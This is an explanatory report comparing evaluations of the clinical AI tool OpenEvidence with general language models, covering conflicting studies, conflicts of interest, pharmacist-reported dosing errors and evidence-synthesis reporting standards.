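In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions. The NYU team published first, in Nature Medicine on 12 June. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the journal paper appeared, and Feng and colleagues released their preprint less than two weeks later.

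| | NYU team | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 HealthBench conversations and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked an internal version of GPT | 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and 187 from HealthBench |
| Physician graders | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Physicians' task | Rate each answer alone on a four-point scale | Choose the better of two answers on five measures |
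| Leading systems | General models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenEvidence |
| OpenEvidence's part | Criticised the study after publication | Supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders |

The first two NYU tests used public questions, which companies may have included in their models' training data. Nadler says OpenEvidence chose not to train on them. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at the company that owns UpToDate, says that language models score the answers on HealthBench and tend to favour answers from related models. Feng and colleagues' data partly support this. When they used GPT-5.5 as a judge, it strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the systems correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order).

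The 100 questions from NYU doctors were private, so these objections don't apply to them, and the general models did better on them too. But those questions came from people using a general chatbot, while the questions in the other study came from people using OpenEvidence and were much longer. Each type of system did best on its own users' questions, perhaps because doctors learn what a tool is good at and use it for that.

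Feng and colleagues measured the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, it was 24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%, so the graders rated the other 40% about equal. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's overall win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

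OpenEvidence also led by 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one and by 22.6 points among graders without an OpenEvidence account, so neither length nor familiarity fully explains the result. It led on accuracy by 14.1 points on the HealthBench questions, which OpenEvidence had not supplied.

The study is good evidence that the physicians who took part preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but much weaker evidence that those answers were more often right. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and compare them on five measures, which is too little time to look up references. In the main analysis, they rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations. Agreement was also low, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on how easy the answer was to verify. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the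 survey.

Neither study shows how well these products handle contested evidence. Feng and colleagues graded answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness. A grader might have marked down an answer that was overconfident or left out a harm, but the scores don't show whether this happened. The NYU team's multiple-choice questions can't measure expressed certainty, and HealthBench's uncertainty criteria are often about missing patient details rather than weak studies.

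The two studies differ in so many ways that readers can't tell which difference reversed the result. A follow-up could put both sets of doctors' questions to the same systems and grade all the answers by both methods. If the winner changed with the questions, a hospital should test products on its own doctors' questions. If it changed with the grading, the researchers would need to check a sample of answers against the evidence to find out which method to trust. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, but they note that the NYU questions are not yet public.

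### Who benefits from the result

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest", according to JMIR, and asked Nature Medicine to retract the paper and apologise. It pointed out that NYU doctors were developing their own clinical model. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* puts OpenEvidence's valuation at 17 billion (12 billion US dollars, by Palmer's account), so the company also had a lot at stake.

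Feng and colleagues disclose OpenEvidence's role in their study, and none of them is affiliated with the company. Feng specified the analysis in advance with two colleagues and ran it without knowing which system was which. These safeguards protect the analysis, but the company still influenced which questions and graders were available. One author, Anupam Jena, also co-wrote the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's users, and three of his co-authors on that study work for the company.

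Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, describes a more direct conflict of interest. Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, released research in October in which its own dose-checking tool outperformed general AI models. Doximity chose the comparison, and a tool built to check doses should beat a general chatbot at that task. The errors Doximity found in the general models may still be real, and an independent pharmacist could confirm them one by one, but the ranking deserves less trust until someone else picks the questions.

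An audit report should state who chose the questions, who paid the graders, who saw the results before publication and whether a company could stop publication. A company can reasonably be allowed to correct factual errors, but it should not control which questions count.

### Errors that pharmacists found

Jessica Bergsbaken, a pharmacist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and four colleagues reviewed earlier research on OpenEvidence and asked it questions about drug treatment. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

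The second error is easy to miss, because every sentence in a summary of the wrong study can be accurate. *Article of Interest* (2026), from the Wisconsin librarians' association WHSLA, notes that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources. Examples chosen by experts can reveal such errors and suggest what a larger audit should look for, but they don't show how often the errors occur.

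The university publicised the findings on 8 September, but the paper was already out by 15 June, so the researchers had tested an earlier version of the product. Also on 8 September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company had introduced three new models for clinicians. Its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. That score does not show whether the errors with the heart drug and the miscarriage question are gone. Auditors could check by repeating the pharmacists' questions several times each.

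### Guidance and reporting standards

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes the evidence on the product as heterogeneous. Common standards would make such evaluations easier to compare. Existing guidance on AI in evidence synthesis is mainly for people who produce reviews, but auditors can use parts of it.

RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) gives separate recommendations to tool developers, review authors, publishers and others. Developers should evaluate their tools openly and be clear about their limitations. In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence backed RAISE in a joint position statement. Under the statement, review authors are responsible for their review, including any part done with AI. They must be able to show that the AI does not compromise the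 review's methods, and they must report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement.

In 2024, NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, published its position on the use of AI in evidence that companies and others submit to it. NICE says they should use AI only where it has a clear benefit, explain what they did and keep people involved in the work.

These documents set general rules and no specific test for any of the three properties. They protect the properties indirectly, because the usual review methods still apply:

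- on uncertainty, the authors of a Cochrane review still have to assess certainty with GRADE, and under the joint statement they must disclose it if AI suggested a rating;
- on harms, they still have to plan which harms to look for and report what they found;
- on limits, they still have to consider how far the results apply to other patients and settings.

A doctor reading an answer from OpenEvidence has no review author who is responsible for these steps.

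Two reporting checklists from 2025 are closer to what an auditor needs. CHART covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care more widely. Both require researchers to identify the model and explain how they prompted it and judged its output. These details make an audit easier to repeat, but researchers still choose what to measure, so a study could follow either checklist and report only overall accuracy.

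An auditor who follows CHART can add the missing measures to the plan: inflation and over-hedging rates for certainty, separate recall for benefits and harms, and the share of the source's limits that each answer keeps. Graders can measure all of these from the saved answers, which takes more grading time but doesn't require entering more questions.
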